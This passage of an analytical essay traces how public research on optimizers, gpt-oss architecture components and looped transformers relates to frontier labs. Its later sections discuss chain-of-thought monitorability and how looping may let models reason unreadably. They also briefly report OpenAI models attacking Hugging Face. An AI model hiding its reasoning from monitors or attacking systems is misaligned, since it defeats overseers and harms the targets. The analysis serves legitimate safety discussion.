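### What Google already had

In 2018 Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer, who worked at Google, published an optimizer called Shampoo. For each matrix of gradients *G*, it keeps running averages of *GGᵀ* and *GᵀG*, which record how the rows and the columns vary together. Calling these averages *L* and *R*, its update is

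*L^(−1/4) × G × R^(−1/4)*

If Shampoo uses only the latest gradient instead of averages, this formula gives exactly the orthogonal version of *G*. With the matrix from the earlier example, *GGᵀ* has the singular values 25 and 1. Raising them to the power −1/4 gives 1/√5 and 1. The formula applies these factors on both sides of *G*, so the 5 becomes 5 × 1/√5 × 1/√5 = 1 and the 1 stays the same. Muon is therefore Shampoo without the averages but with momentum, calculated in a way that takes less computation.

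Bernstein and Laker Newhouse had pointed out this connection in a paper shortly before the October record and suggested Newton–Schulz iteration for the calculation. Both later co-wrote the blog post. Rohan Anil, the first author of a 2020 Google paper on scaling up Shampoo, posted the same algebra on X within days of the record. Evidently, people who knew Shampoo well could see how Muon worked.

Other researchers had also developed methods close to Muon. David Carlson and colleagues orthogonalised gradients in 2015, and Mark Tuddenham and colleagues did so in 2022, adding momentum afterwards. In the 2022 paper, the method did worse than a well-tuned standard optimizer, and Jordan thinks this may be why nobody cited it. Muon applies momentum before orthogonalising, which worked better. A lab that had tested the 2022 method would have had good reason to reject it, and would have needed Jordan's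 results to reconsider.

Google also used Shampoo in practice. In 2022 Anil and colleagues described it as part of the system that predicts clicks on Google's search ads. In 2024, before Muon appeared, Google wrote in the Gemini 1.5 technical report that it had trained the smaller Flash model with "higher-order preconditioned methods". Shampoo belongs to this family, though Google didn't name the optimizer it used. This is unusually good evidence of prior use at a frontier lab, because Google disclosed it when there was no rival discovery to claim credit for. It shows that Google had something similar, but not that it had Muon. Since Qiu and colleagues found that Shampoo and Muon saved about the same amount, Google probably had little to gain from Muon beyond lower memory use and a simpler calculation.

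The idea was available to other labs too. Meta released free software for running Shampoo on many GPUs in 2023. Another group published SOAP, which combines Shampoo with AdamW's method, a few weeks before Muon's record. Wen and colleagues found that SOAP overtook Muon when they trained small models on a lot of text. If Jordan had published nothing, a lab that wanted this kind of optimizer could have started with SOAP. It would have had to accept SOAP's much greater memory use and, as Khona and colleagues later found, fix its instability with large batches.

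### What OpenAI's hiring of Jordan shows

OpenAI hired Jordan around the end of 2024. Yuchen Jin, a co-author who had paid for most of the computing time, later wrote on X that the blog post had got Jordan the job, and guessed that OpenAI might be using Muon to train GPT-5. Jin did not work at OpenAI, and the company has not confirmed the guess.

OpenAI's hiring of Jordan is only weak evidence that Muon was new to the lab. A lab that already had something similar might also want to hire the person who found it independently, and its staff would be well placed to recognise good work. Jordan had also shown that he could run careful experiments and organise a contest that others wanted to join, which would be useful to OpenAI whichever optimizer it used. Suppose the chance of OpenAI making him an offer was 60% if Muon was new to it and 40% if it wasn't. Someone who initially thought the two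 cases equally likely should then raise the chance that it was new from 50% to only 60%. These numbers are invented, but a much larger difference between the two chances of an offer would be hard to justify.

The hiring is better evidence that publishing Muon could have affected OpenAI. A new employee knows about the failed experiments and small fixes that never reach a blog post, and can argue for the method inside the company. Jordan became known for Muon because he published it, so if OpenAI adopted it sooner because he was there, the earlier adoption is part of the counterfactual impact of publishing. Hiring can have this effect even when the lab had already read about a technique and set it aside.

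An outsider would need to know which optimizer OpenAI used before October 2024 to tell whether Muon was new to the company. A former employee or dated internal code could show this, for instance. Inspecting a model's weights would not settle the question, because the same architecture can be trained with Muon or another optimizer. OpenAI and Anthropic have not said publicly which optimizer they use for their main models, and Google has not said whether it has replaced its earlier methods with Muon.

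## What OpenAI's gpt-oss models reveal about the use of public methods

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI usually keeps its designs secret, and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the architecture, hardware and training method for reasons of competition and safety. But the released code and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describe the architecture of gpt-oss. Nearly all of it matches published research, including work by a student intern and by independent researchers. OpenAI therefore uses public methods in at least some of its models, although it may have known some of these methods before they were public.

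Outsiders can learn much less about training from the release, because OpenAI published neither the training code nor the data. The company did disclose that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. It also disclosed that it trained both models with FlashAttention, so at least one frontier lab has used that university method in training.

### The parts and where they came from

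The larger model has 117 billion parameters in 36 layers. It is a mixture of experts with 128 experts in each layer, and the router picks four of them for each token. Each token therefore uses only 5.1 billion parameters.

Two features shrink the key-value cache. With grouped-query attention, one of Google's methods for sharing keys and values, the 64 attention heads in each layer need only eight sets. In every second layer, each token can draw on only the latest 128 tokens, so a program can discard that layer's older keys and values. OpenAI published a design with such local layers in 2019 and used it in GPT-3. For a text of 131,072 tokens, the longest that gpt-oss accepts, the larger model's cache would take up about 77 gigabytes without either feature. Sharing keys and values reduces this to 9.7 gigabytes, and the local layers reduce it further to 4.8.

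Such histories are easy to get wrong. Raschka, in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* (2025), first traces local layers to Longformer, a 2020 paper. He then says he learned from OpenAI's announcement that GPT-3 already had them, and found this stated in the GPT-3 paper, which had been public for five years.

YaRN, the method OpenAI used to make the models handle long texts, came from outside the large companies. Models like gpt-oss mark a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key. Some pairs turn quickly from one token to the next, while others turn so slowly that they never complete a circle in the texts used for training. Longer texts then produce angles that the model has never seen. An earlier remedy, Position Interpolation, slows every pair by the same factor, but this makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, slow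 only some of the pairs. For Meta's Llama models, they recommend these settings:

- Pairs that turn less than once over the original text length slow down by the full factor.
- Pairs that turn more than 32 times keep their speed.
- Pairs in between slow down by an intermediate amount.

YaRN also concentrates the attention weights by an amount that depends on how much longer the new texts are. A developer can do most of the training on short texts, which is cheaper, and switch to longer ones at the end. Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2's context window from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000 with 600 extra training steps. They report that YaRN needs a tenth as many tokens as previous methods.

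Researchers at Nous Research, EleutherAI and the University of Geneva wrote the YaRN paper, building on online posts by users called kaiokendev, bloc97 and emozilla. Two of these names also appear in the paper's contact addresses. Kaiokendev had proposed Position Interpolation at about the same time as a team that included a Meta researcher, another case of parallel discovery. Meta's Code Llama then used the equivalent of bloc97's improvement under a different name, and Meta may have borrowed it or found it independently.

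### Attention sinks

The most unusual part of gpt-oss is a small addition to softmax. Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head has to put attention somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that models put much of this surplus attention on the first few tokens, whatever those are. They called these tokens attention sinks.

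Guangxuan Xiao, a researcher at MIT, began this work as an intern at Meta, trying to make chatbots handle endless conversations. Keeping only the latest tokens in the cache saved memory but made the models fail. With the latest 1,024 tokens, a Llama 2 model had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 instead reduced it to 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered. The team's method, StreamingLLM, therefore always keeps the first four tokens. It worked on texts of 4 million tokens and was up to 22 times as fast as recalculating the recent tokens' keys and values at every step.

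In gpt-oss, each head instead has a learned number *s*, which adds a term to the bottom of the softmax fraction:

*weight of token i = e^(xᵢ) / (e^s + e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ))*

Here *x₁* to *xₙ* are the tokens' scores. As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, the model discards the share that goes to *s*, so the remaining weights can add up to much less than 1. Suppose *s* is 3 and a head scores three tokens at 0 each. Ordinary softmax would give each token 33%, but this version gives each about 4%. If one of the tokens scores 6 instead, that token gets 95%. The head can therefore contribute very little to the output when no token is relevant.

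The added term probably makes the local layers work better, though it does not reduce the amount of computation. After 128 tokens, these layers no longer have access to the start of the text, and Xiao's models failed under the same condition. In MIT Han Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* (2025), Xiao also speculates that the term helps gpt-oss work with 4-bit numbers by preventing extreme values. The term may not completely replace the first token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that gpt-oss still uses that token to store information, because *s* has no value list to add to the output.

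Evan Miller proposed a simpler version on his website in 2023, which adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction. This is the same as fixing *s* at 0, and *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes the gpt-oss version as Miller's with a learned number. Xiao and colleagues compared Miller's version with their own, which puts an extra token with a learned key and value at the start of every text. They trained three models with 160 million parameters. With only the first token and the latest 1,023 in the cache, perplexity was 18.01 with the learned token, 18.49 for an ordinary model and 19.90 with Miller's version. They advised developers to train future models with a learned sink token.

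### Four-bit experts and what OpenAI credits

OpenAI stores the experts' parameters in MXFP4, a number format from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware standards. Each parameter takes 4 bits, and every 32 parameters share an 8-bit scaling factor, for an average of 4.25 bits per parameter. The larger model's 115 billion expert parameters take up about 61 gigabytes, compared with 229 at 16 bits, and the whole model fits on one 80-gigabyte chip. OpenAI used this format during the later stages of training so the model could adapt to the rounding.

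In the model card OpenAI cites at least one public source for each of these parts.

| Part of gpt-oss | Sources OpenAI cites | Where they came from | How OpenAI describes the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating local and full attention | Sparse Transformers (2019), GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI | "Following GPT-3" |
| Shared keys and values | Papers from 2019 and 2023 | Google | Uses the method |
| Longer texts | YaRN (2023) | Nous Research, EleutherAI, University of Geneva | "using YaRN" |
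| Learned term in softmax | Miller (2023), Xiao and colleagues (2023) | Miller's website; MIT, Meta and others | "similar to" both |
| 4-bit experts | MXFP4 specification (2023) | Open Compute Project | Uses the format |

The last column matters most for the softmax term. Xiao writes that OpenAI "explicitly attributes" the design to StreamingLLM, but OpenAI only calls the two similar. A company can say that about its own invention after noticing similar published work.

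OpenAI also made changes for which it cites no source. It calls its version of SwiGLU, a common function inside the experts, "unconventional" because it adds a residual connection and limits extreme values. NVIDIA gives the limits as −7 and 7 in its documentation for the models.

### Whether OpenAI learned the methods from the papers

An open-weight model can prove prior use only if the lab trained it before the method was public. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on data that runs to June 2024, later than every source in the table. GPT-2 is old enough to be useful evidence. It has attention sinks, according to *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), but uses ordinary softmax, so OpenAI had not built a remedy into its 2019 model. OpenAI released no open-weight language model in the following six years, and outsiders can't tell when in that time it first tried a remedy.

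OpenAI could well have discovered the problem for itself, since it occurred in its own models. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax models must form sinks to do well at certain tasks. Several groups that weren't working on chatbots noticed something similar. Xiao recounts that researchers saw it in Google's BERT in 2019, and that others at Meta saw it in image models the summer of his internship. OpenAI had another reason to look, because GPT-3's local layers could also lose access to the first tokens.

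OpenAI's remedy also differs from Xiao's. Xiao's sink token has a key, so each later token can give it more or less attention, whereas OpenAI's *s* is the same for every token. But a lab that had read both publications could easily have combined Miller's formula with Xiao's finding that a learned sink worked better than a fixed one. The design is therefore about as consistent with independent discovery as with borrowing.

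OpenAI is much more likely to have borrowed YaRN. It uses the method's name, and the method includes arbitrary values, such as the limits of 1 and 32 turns, which Peng and colleagues found by experimenting with Llama models. If OpenAI's code contains the same numbers, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Such details are better evidence of copying than a general idea like letting a head ignore the text, because there are few natural ways to do that.

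Even so, OpenAI may have gained little from YaRN. The company already had some way to handle long texts, since GPT-4 could accept 32,000 tokens about six months before the paper came out, and its credits list a separate long-context team. Without YaRN, OpenAI would probably have used its existing method or Position Interpolation for gpt-oss, possibly at a higher training cost.

OpenAI could also have learned about any of these methods from new employees. Raschka speculates that leading models resemble each other partly because staff often move between companies. Publication would then matter less than the table suggests, at least for methods other companies were already using.

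### Whether the public parts hide private ones

OpenAI may have built gpt-oss from public methods because it wanted to keep its better ones secret. It had withheld GPT-4's architecture partly for competitive reasons, and it would have had the same reasons in 2025. If OpenAI did hold back better methods, the architecture of gpt-oss is weak evidence of what is in the models it sells. Apart from secrecy, standard components also suit an open release because other people's software can already run them.

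The learned softmax term and the altered SwiGLU were not standard, and NVIDIA calls the softmax "novel". Both count against the two explanations, because a company that wanted only to hide its methods, or only to make its model easy to run, would have had good reason to leave them out. But they may be minor tricks that OpenAI didn't mind revealing.

The absence of some public methods from gpt-oss is also hard to interpret. The smaller model has 32 experts in each layer, whereas a Qwen3 model of similar size has 128 much smaller ones. Raschka finds this surprising, because the recent trend has been towards many small experts. Neither gpt-oss model uses MLA, DeepSeek's method for shrinking the cache, which had been public for more than a year. But OpenAI had little need for it. On long texts, gpt-oss stores an average of about 512 numbers per token in each layer, because half of its layers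 store almost nothing. DeepSeek-V3, which uses MLA, stores 576, although it is a much larger model. A lab can therefore leave out a good public method because it has another way to get the same saving.

The models' test results suggest that the architecture wasn't deliberately poor. In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1% on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, compared with 81.4% for o4-mini, a model OpenAI was selling at the time. But much of that score may come from gpt-oss's reinforcement learning, which was similar to that used for OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI also hasn't published o4-mini's size or running cost, and a secret efficiency technique could make o4-mini much cheaper to run without improving its score.

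The best evidence would be the architecture of a closed OpenAI model from the same period, such as o4-mini. If it has the same components as gpt-oss, then gpt-oss is a fair sample of what the company uses; otherwise, OpenAI probably chose the gpt-oss components for the release. To learn whether the company found the softmax term independently, outsiders would need code or experiment logs dated before the summer of 2023. A former employee's recollection could help if it included a date and some detail of the design, since "we knew about sinks" could mean anything from having seen a chart in a meeting to having a working fix.

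Knowledge of sinks has also reached Google DeepMind, another frontier lab. Gu, a researcher there and at the National University of Singapore, discusses in a talk why OpenAI and the developers of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next took sinks into account. The talk covers two papers on sinks, both of which came out after Xiao's.

### Tensor Programs V and GPT-4

Another trace concerns training, which gpt-oss reveals little about. The best learning rate depends on a model's width, so a developer would ordinarily have to search for it at full size, which is too expensive for a very large model. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), a joint paper from Microsoft and OpenAI, gives rules for adjusting the starting parameters and the learning rates of different layers to the model's width. With these rules, the best settings for a small model stay close to the best for a large one, so a developer can tune the small model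 and avoid most of the cost of tuning at full size.

OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-4. It wrote that extensive tuning was "not feasible" for such large training runs and that it had developed optimization methods that behave predictably at different scales. Using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute, it accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. It doesn't cite *Tensor Programs V* in that discussion, only in the introduction, in a block of 34 references on progress in language models. The block also includes FlashAttention and the earlier Google paper on computing attention in blocks. These citations show that OpenAI knew of all three papers by March 2023, but not that it used any of them for GPT-4.

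The credits are more informative. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) lists the paper's ten authors in its references, and five of them worked on GPT-4's training: Igor Babuschkin, David Farhi, Jakub Pachocki, Nick Ryder and Szymon Sidor. Pachocki led the work on optimization, Sidor was his deputy and Farhi managed the team. They are unlikely to have ignored their own method, although they may have replaced it with something better.

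OpenAI already knew the paper's findings because its staff helped write it, so publication could have helped Google or Anthropic but not OpenAI. The collaboration with Microsoft, however, could have changed how OpenAI trained its models. Co-authors Greg Yang and Edward Hu had published the underlying theory in 2021, but without the joint project, OpenAI's staff would have had to notice it and turn it into a usable method on their own.

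### SGLang at xAI

The use of public software can be easier to trace than the use of a public method, because two groups don't write the same program by chance. *SGLang* (2023) introduced free software that university researchers wrote for running language models. It keeps the key-value caches of earlier requests so a new request with the same beginning can reuse them. This saves a lot of computation when thousands of users' requests start with the same instructions.

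xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has reportedly used SGLang to run its Grok models. If so, parallel discovery can't explain it, and xAI got a working recipe as well as an idea. The gain still depends on what xAI would have done otherwise. It could have adapted vLLM or paid its own engineers to write a similar program, so SGLang's release probably saved it some engineering time and whatever speed the alternative would have lacked.

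## Looped transformers, from university papers to reports about GPT-6 Astra

A looped transformer sends each token through the same layers several times before it produces the next one, so the model does more computation without having more parameters. Google researchers published the idea in 2018, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups showed that it works in language models with billions of parameters. In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had used it in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. Safety researchers objected because a looped model may do more of its reasoning internally, where people can't read it.

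### How a loop adds depth

A model's depth is the number of layers that each token passes through. In an ordinary transformer, this is the number of layers in the model. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives an example with four layers, of which the second and third form a loop. If each token goes around the loop three times, it passes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the model has a depth of eight.

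Suppose these layers work with lists of 2,048 numbers. A standard layer of that width has about 50 million parameters (12 × 2,048²), so the four layers have about 200 million. Every pass through a layer uses all its parameters. The looped model therefore does as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with eight layers and 400 million parameters, but needs half the memory for parameters.

Looping saves no memory in the key-value cache. As Raschka points out in an article on Astra, a layer receives different inputs on its second pass, so it produces different keys and values that must be stored separately. The developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight looped model, tried sharing one set of keys and values between both passes, which halved the cache but made the model worse.

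*AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) describes looping as a way to use less computing power for each prompt. Looping can do this only if a smaller looped model performs as well as a larger ordinary one, or if the looped model writes fewer tokens before it reaches an answer. Looping by itself adds computation, because each extra pass through a layer takes as much computation as an extra layer.

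Looping also helps with some tasks more than others. In a June 2025 paper on "virtual logic depth", which Raschka summarises, looping hardly changed how much information a model could store, but it improved the model's results on multi-step mathematics problems.

### The public record from 2018 to 2026

The 2018 paper *Universal Transformers* applied a single layer repeatedly. In one version, a small trained function determined when to stop processing each token, so some tokens could get more passes than others. The design beat ordinary transformers on several language and algorithmic tasks. But researchers mostly saw looping as a way to save parameters, and developers of large models usually run short of computing power first.

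In 2025 Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues at Google found that, on reasoning tasks, a few layers looped many times could come close to a deeper model with separate layers. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay that includes an AI-written summary of the research, accuracy in their tests rose roughly with the logarithm of depth, so going from 4 layers to 8 would help about as much as going from 8 to 16.

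Jonas Geiping and colleagues, a mostly academic group, went much further in the same year. They trained Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens. It has two layers at the start, four in the loop and two at the end, so at 32 loops its depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2, or 132 layers. The number of loops varied at random during training, with an average of 32, so the model learned to work with different amounts of computation. Users can choose the number of loops when they run the finished model, and Geiping and colleagues tested up to 64. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, mostly stopped improving after about eight loops, while mathematics and programming scores improved with more loops.

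ByteDance's Ouro models, also from 2025, have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and loop four times. Their developers reported results that compared well with those of larger ordinary models.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that such comparisons make looping look better than it is. Looping a model four times roughly quadruples its training compute, so the larger Ouro model should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters. For Huginn they put the figure at 112 billion, but this multiplies every parameter by 32 when only the middle four layers loop. Huginn's eight layers make 132 passes in total, an average of 16.5 each, so it should be compared with a model about half that size. The objection is still serious, because making a model N times larger had usually worked better than looping it N times for the same training compute.

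Gao and colleagues at IQuest Research designed a model called Loopie to overcome this. Earlier models such as Ouro ran through the whole stack of layers and then started again, while Loopie runs each layer twice before moving on to the next. The team reduced an ordinary 48-layer design to 24 layers that each run twice, which keeps the amount of arithmetic about the same. Training programs have to keep intermediate results for the backward pass, and Loopie's program kept one set for each of the 24 layers instead of one for each time a layer ran. The freed memory let each chip process twice as much text at a time, which used the chips more efficiently.

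The team used the time saved to train a larger model, with 27 layers instead of 24 and lists of 2,304 numbers instead of 2,048. Each training step involved about 1.42 times as much arithmetic as in the 48-layer design but took about as long. Gao and colleagues report that Loopie, with 20 billion parameters, substantially outperformed an ordinary model with 30 billion. Part of that advantage comes from making better use of the chips, so a lab whose training software already kept its chips busy would probably gain less.

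*SMELT* (2026) matched the amount of arithmetic instead of the training time. Its design loops the middle half of the layers twice, makes the model narrower to offset the extra passes, and adds experts to restore the number of parameters. By Raschka's account, curves fitted to the results suggest it reaches the same error with 6.8% to 18% less training compute. That is a compute-equivalent gain of 1.07 to 1.22, well below the 1.9 Moonshot reported for Muon.

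| Model | First public | Layers stored | Loops | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Transformer | 2018 | 1 | Varies | Varies |
| Huginn | 2025 | 8, of which 4 loop | 32 on average in training | 132 at 32 loops |
| Ouro (2.6 billion parameters) | 2025 | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | July 2026 | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Loopie (20 billion parameters) | July 2026 | 27 | 2 | 54 |

The teams behind Nanbeige, Loopie and *SMELT* all chose two loops. Nanbeige's developers found that more loops brought small gains but made training slower and less stable. However, the best number may depend on the task. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared a small looped model with an ordinary one about twice its size, at equal training compute. With four or five loops, the small model matched the larger one on reasoning tests but did worse overall. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) gives a recipe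 for using more than two loops and reports experiments with up to six.

### What The Information reported and what OpenAI confirmed

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* appeared on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began releasing Astra. It said an innovative technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the article compared OpenAI's approach to that of Geiping and colleagues. It also said OpenAI was limiting its use of the technique to keep the model's written reasoning legible.

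Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours. He complained of "confused reporting" and wrote that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not say whether Astra uses loops.

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers. Astral Codex Ten supposes, for illustration, that it was 120. Under Pachocki's statement, Astra's depth could then be as high as 240. An ordinary model with 240 layers and a model with 60 layers that loops four times would both fit. Even a model built like Huginn would fit, since its depth at 32 loops is only 132. The statement therefore limits Astra's depth but does little to narrow down the number of loops. The essay's guess is three or four. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra loops, but he stresses that OpenAI has not officially confirmed it.

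Kahn writes in Fortune that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looped transformers to keep the model's reasoning legible. This comes closer to a confirmation, since the researchers would be conceding that Astra has loops. But Kahn is paraphrasing, and Pachocki's post doesn't mention loops.

Kahn also reports, again in paraphrase, that Pachocki promised more details of Astra's architecture. But in the post itself, Pachocki wrote that monitoring a model's written reasoning was becoming harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and he promised to explain those reasons soon.

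According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, he kept that promise within days by publishing *An Alien Mind*, an essay on why such monitoring is necessary and difficult. In November, Pachocki and fourteen colleagues (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that "some architectural changes" help models reason without writing out their steps. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict text, even though the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

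The promised details of the architecture seem not to have appeared. On 5 December, LessWrong user draganover (2026) cited both of OpenAI's publications in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* but still called Astra "reportedly" a looped transformer, with The Information as the source. Others, including Kahn and Understanding AI, treat Astra's loops as established fact.

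There is less evidence about other labs. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, which relies on TechCrunch's account of the original article, says Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also discussed the technique. It would be surprising if they hadn't, given how long the idea had been public. "Discussed" could mean anything from a conversation to a test on a large model.

### Where OpenAI could have got the idea

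If Astra does use loops, OpenAI hardly needed the 2025 papers to learn that looping exists. Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote *Universal Transformers* and the original transformer paper, later joined OpenAI. He knew the idea first-hand and could have told colleagues about any unpublished experiments.

It is harder to explain why OpenAI would have adopted looping only in 2026. Its staff may have read the 2025 papers and reconsidered an idea they had set aside. Huginn showed that a looped model with billions of parameters could train successfully and get better at mathematics with more loops. Astra came out about a year and a half after that paper, which was long enough for OpenAI to test the method and build it into a large model.

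Alternatively, OpenAI's circumstances may have changed. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests that looping becomes more practical as developers spend a larger share of their compute on reinforcement learning. If so, OpenAI could have returned to the 2018 idea without help from the later papers.

Loopie and *SMELT* came out too late to have inspired Astra. If Astra loops only a few times, OpenAI, IQuest and Nanbeige reached similar designs at about the same time, probably without learning from one another. That would be another parallel discovery and would suggest that someone would have made looping competitive around 2026 even if any one paper had gone unpublished.

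The reported resemblance to Huginn is weak evidence of borrowing. The only resemblance the essay describes is that the model can apply the same pass several times before producing a token, which is also true of the model in *Universal Transformers* (2018). The evidence would be good if the model also shared Huginn's peculiarities. Huginn feeds the output of its first layers back in at the start of every loop, and its training varied the number of loops at random. A team working only from *Universal Transformers* would be unlikely to make both choices.

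Most likely, OpenAI already knew the idea and the 2025 results gave its staff a reason to try it at a larger scale. This is a guess, since OpenAI could have been testing looped models privately for years. Outsiders face the same uncertainty about every closed model.

Even if the papers influenced OpenAI, they may have had little effect on the speed of progress. Raschka thinks Astra's strength comes mainly from better training methods and data, and that The Information overestimated what looping contributed. But looping may help larger models more. In *Mixture-of-Recursions*, a 2025 study he describes, an ordinary transformer did best at the smallest size, 135 million parameters, but the looped version caught up at larger sizes and often did better, so a test on small models alone would have led to the wrong conclusion. Nobody has published a comparable test at the scale of a frontier model.

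### How much reasoning moved out of readable text

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read this text, or have another program read it, to check whether a model is doing something it shouldn't. The text may not describe everything the model computes, but it has been useful. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

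The deeper a model is, the more steps it can work through before it has to write the next token. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, therefore wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company might be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

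Raschka replied in an early note that reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning. Ordinary layers also compute in numbers that nobody can read, and developers had been adding layers for years without protest, going from 48 in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3. The essay agrees that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer model, and guesses that it might be slightly easier, because repeating the same parameters restricts what the model can compute.

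OpenAI's own tests showed a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", according to Understanding AI, which quotes the system card, the safety report published with Astra. An independent test found that Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without writing anything were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 solved 20% of some set of tasks, for example, Astra would solve about 68%. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 position paper asking developers to evaluate and report monitorability. The system card did report it.

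None of this proves that loops caused the decline. Raschka attributes the worse results mostly to shorter and less informative chains of thought, which he considers a normal effect of better models. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to perform similarly, and he doubts that many people consider Sol much less interpretable for that reason. The November study by Pachocki and his colleagues partly supports him. It found that models which predict text better can also reason better without writing out their reasoning, whatever the cause of the improvement. But it listed some architectural changes as a separate cause. Inc. Russia reports that the study covered OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to Astra.

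The two sides also disagree about how much depth is too much. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, had proposed counting a model as mainly reliant on text if it never performs more than 100,000 operations in a row without passing its results through readable words. He estimates that GPT-3 performs about 400 in a row for each token, so a model like it could loop 250 times and still qualify. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, considers such limits almost meaningless. Experts on the mathematics of computation told him that restricting depth guarantees little unless the limit is very low.

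One estimate supports Irving's concern. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* draws on a study its author had worked on, which measured how long a task models can complete without writing out their reasoning, based on the time a human would need. The study suggested that 1.3 times as many layers is enough to double that length. At this rate, doubling a model's depth would make the length about six times as great. However, the author has little confidence in the exact figure and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones.

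Critics were more worried about future models than about Astra itself. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said he didn't know whether Astra was much less monitorable than earlier models. But in a post quoted in Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI could massively increase the number of loops if it took the technique further. Adding ordinary layers requires a more expensive training run. With a looped model, a developer may only need to raise the number of loops after training, as Geiping and colleagues did. Greenblatt called this a "dial" and asked OpenAI whether Astra has one.

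Adding more loops may not be worthwhile, however. Each extra loop requires more computation for every token, so a developer with a fixed budget could generate fewer tokens of written reasoning. The AI-written summary in the essay also mentions a 2026 study in which models became unpredictable when they looped more often than in training. If two to four loops is the most economical number for frontier models too, labs have little commercial reason to make their models' reasoning much more opaque in this way.

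Some OpenAI staff were among those who worried about the trend. In September, two of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, made statements similar to Pachocki's about Astra's depth. OpenAI dismissed them and a colleague, Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. In a joint letter, the three wrote that the monitorability of frontier models was degrading and that companies relying on it should not pursue developments that reduce it further. They believe OpenAI dismissed them over their work on this issue. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information.

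### What a vetter could have foreseen

A vetter, who judges before publication whether to release a technique, would probably have approved the Huginn paper if speed had been the only concern. The idea was seven years old, nobody had shown a large gain at equal compute, and other groups were working on it. If Geiping and colleagues had not published, the papers from Google and ByteDance would still have appeared the same year. But the product for counterfactual impact has no factor for whether people can still read a model's reasoning.

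In 2018 a vetter could hardly have anticipated this problem, since language models did not yet write out long chains of thought. By 2025 it was easier to see. The title of Geiping and colleagues' paper includes the words "latent reasoning", meaning reasoning in the model's internal numbers instead of in text. A paper that presented looping only as a way to save memory might not have mentioned the effect, so a vetter would have had to ask what else changes when the method is used on a large reasoning model.

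For people who want small models they can inspect, looping helps with size but makes inspection harder. A looped model has fewer parameters for a given depth, but more of its work takes place between one written word and the next. Saving compute can conflict with readability in other ways. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor, but the extra text makes it more expensive to run.

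Withholding the papers would also have had drawbacks. Because academics had published models like Huginn, outsiders could explain the reported design within days and argue about its risks in some detail. The news about Astra may also have influenced rival labs more than any of the papers did, because it suggested that OpenAI considered looping good enough for its flagship model. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed feared that other companies would follow OpenAI and take looping further.

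## Cryptography, where secret prior knowledge was later revealed

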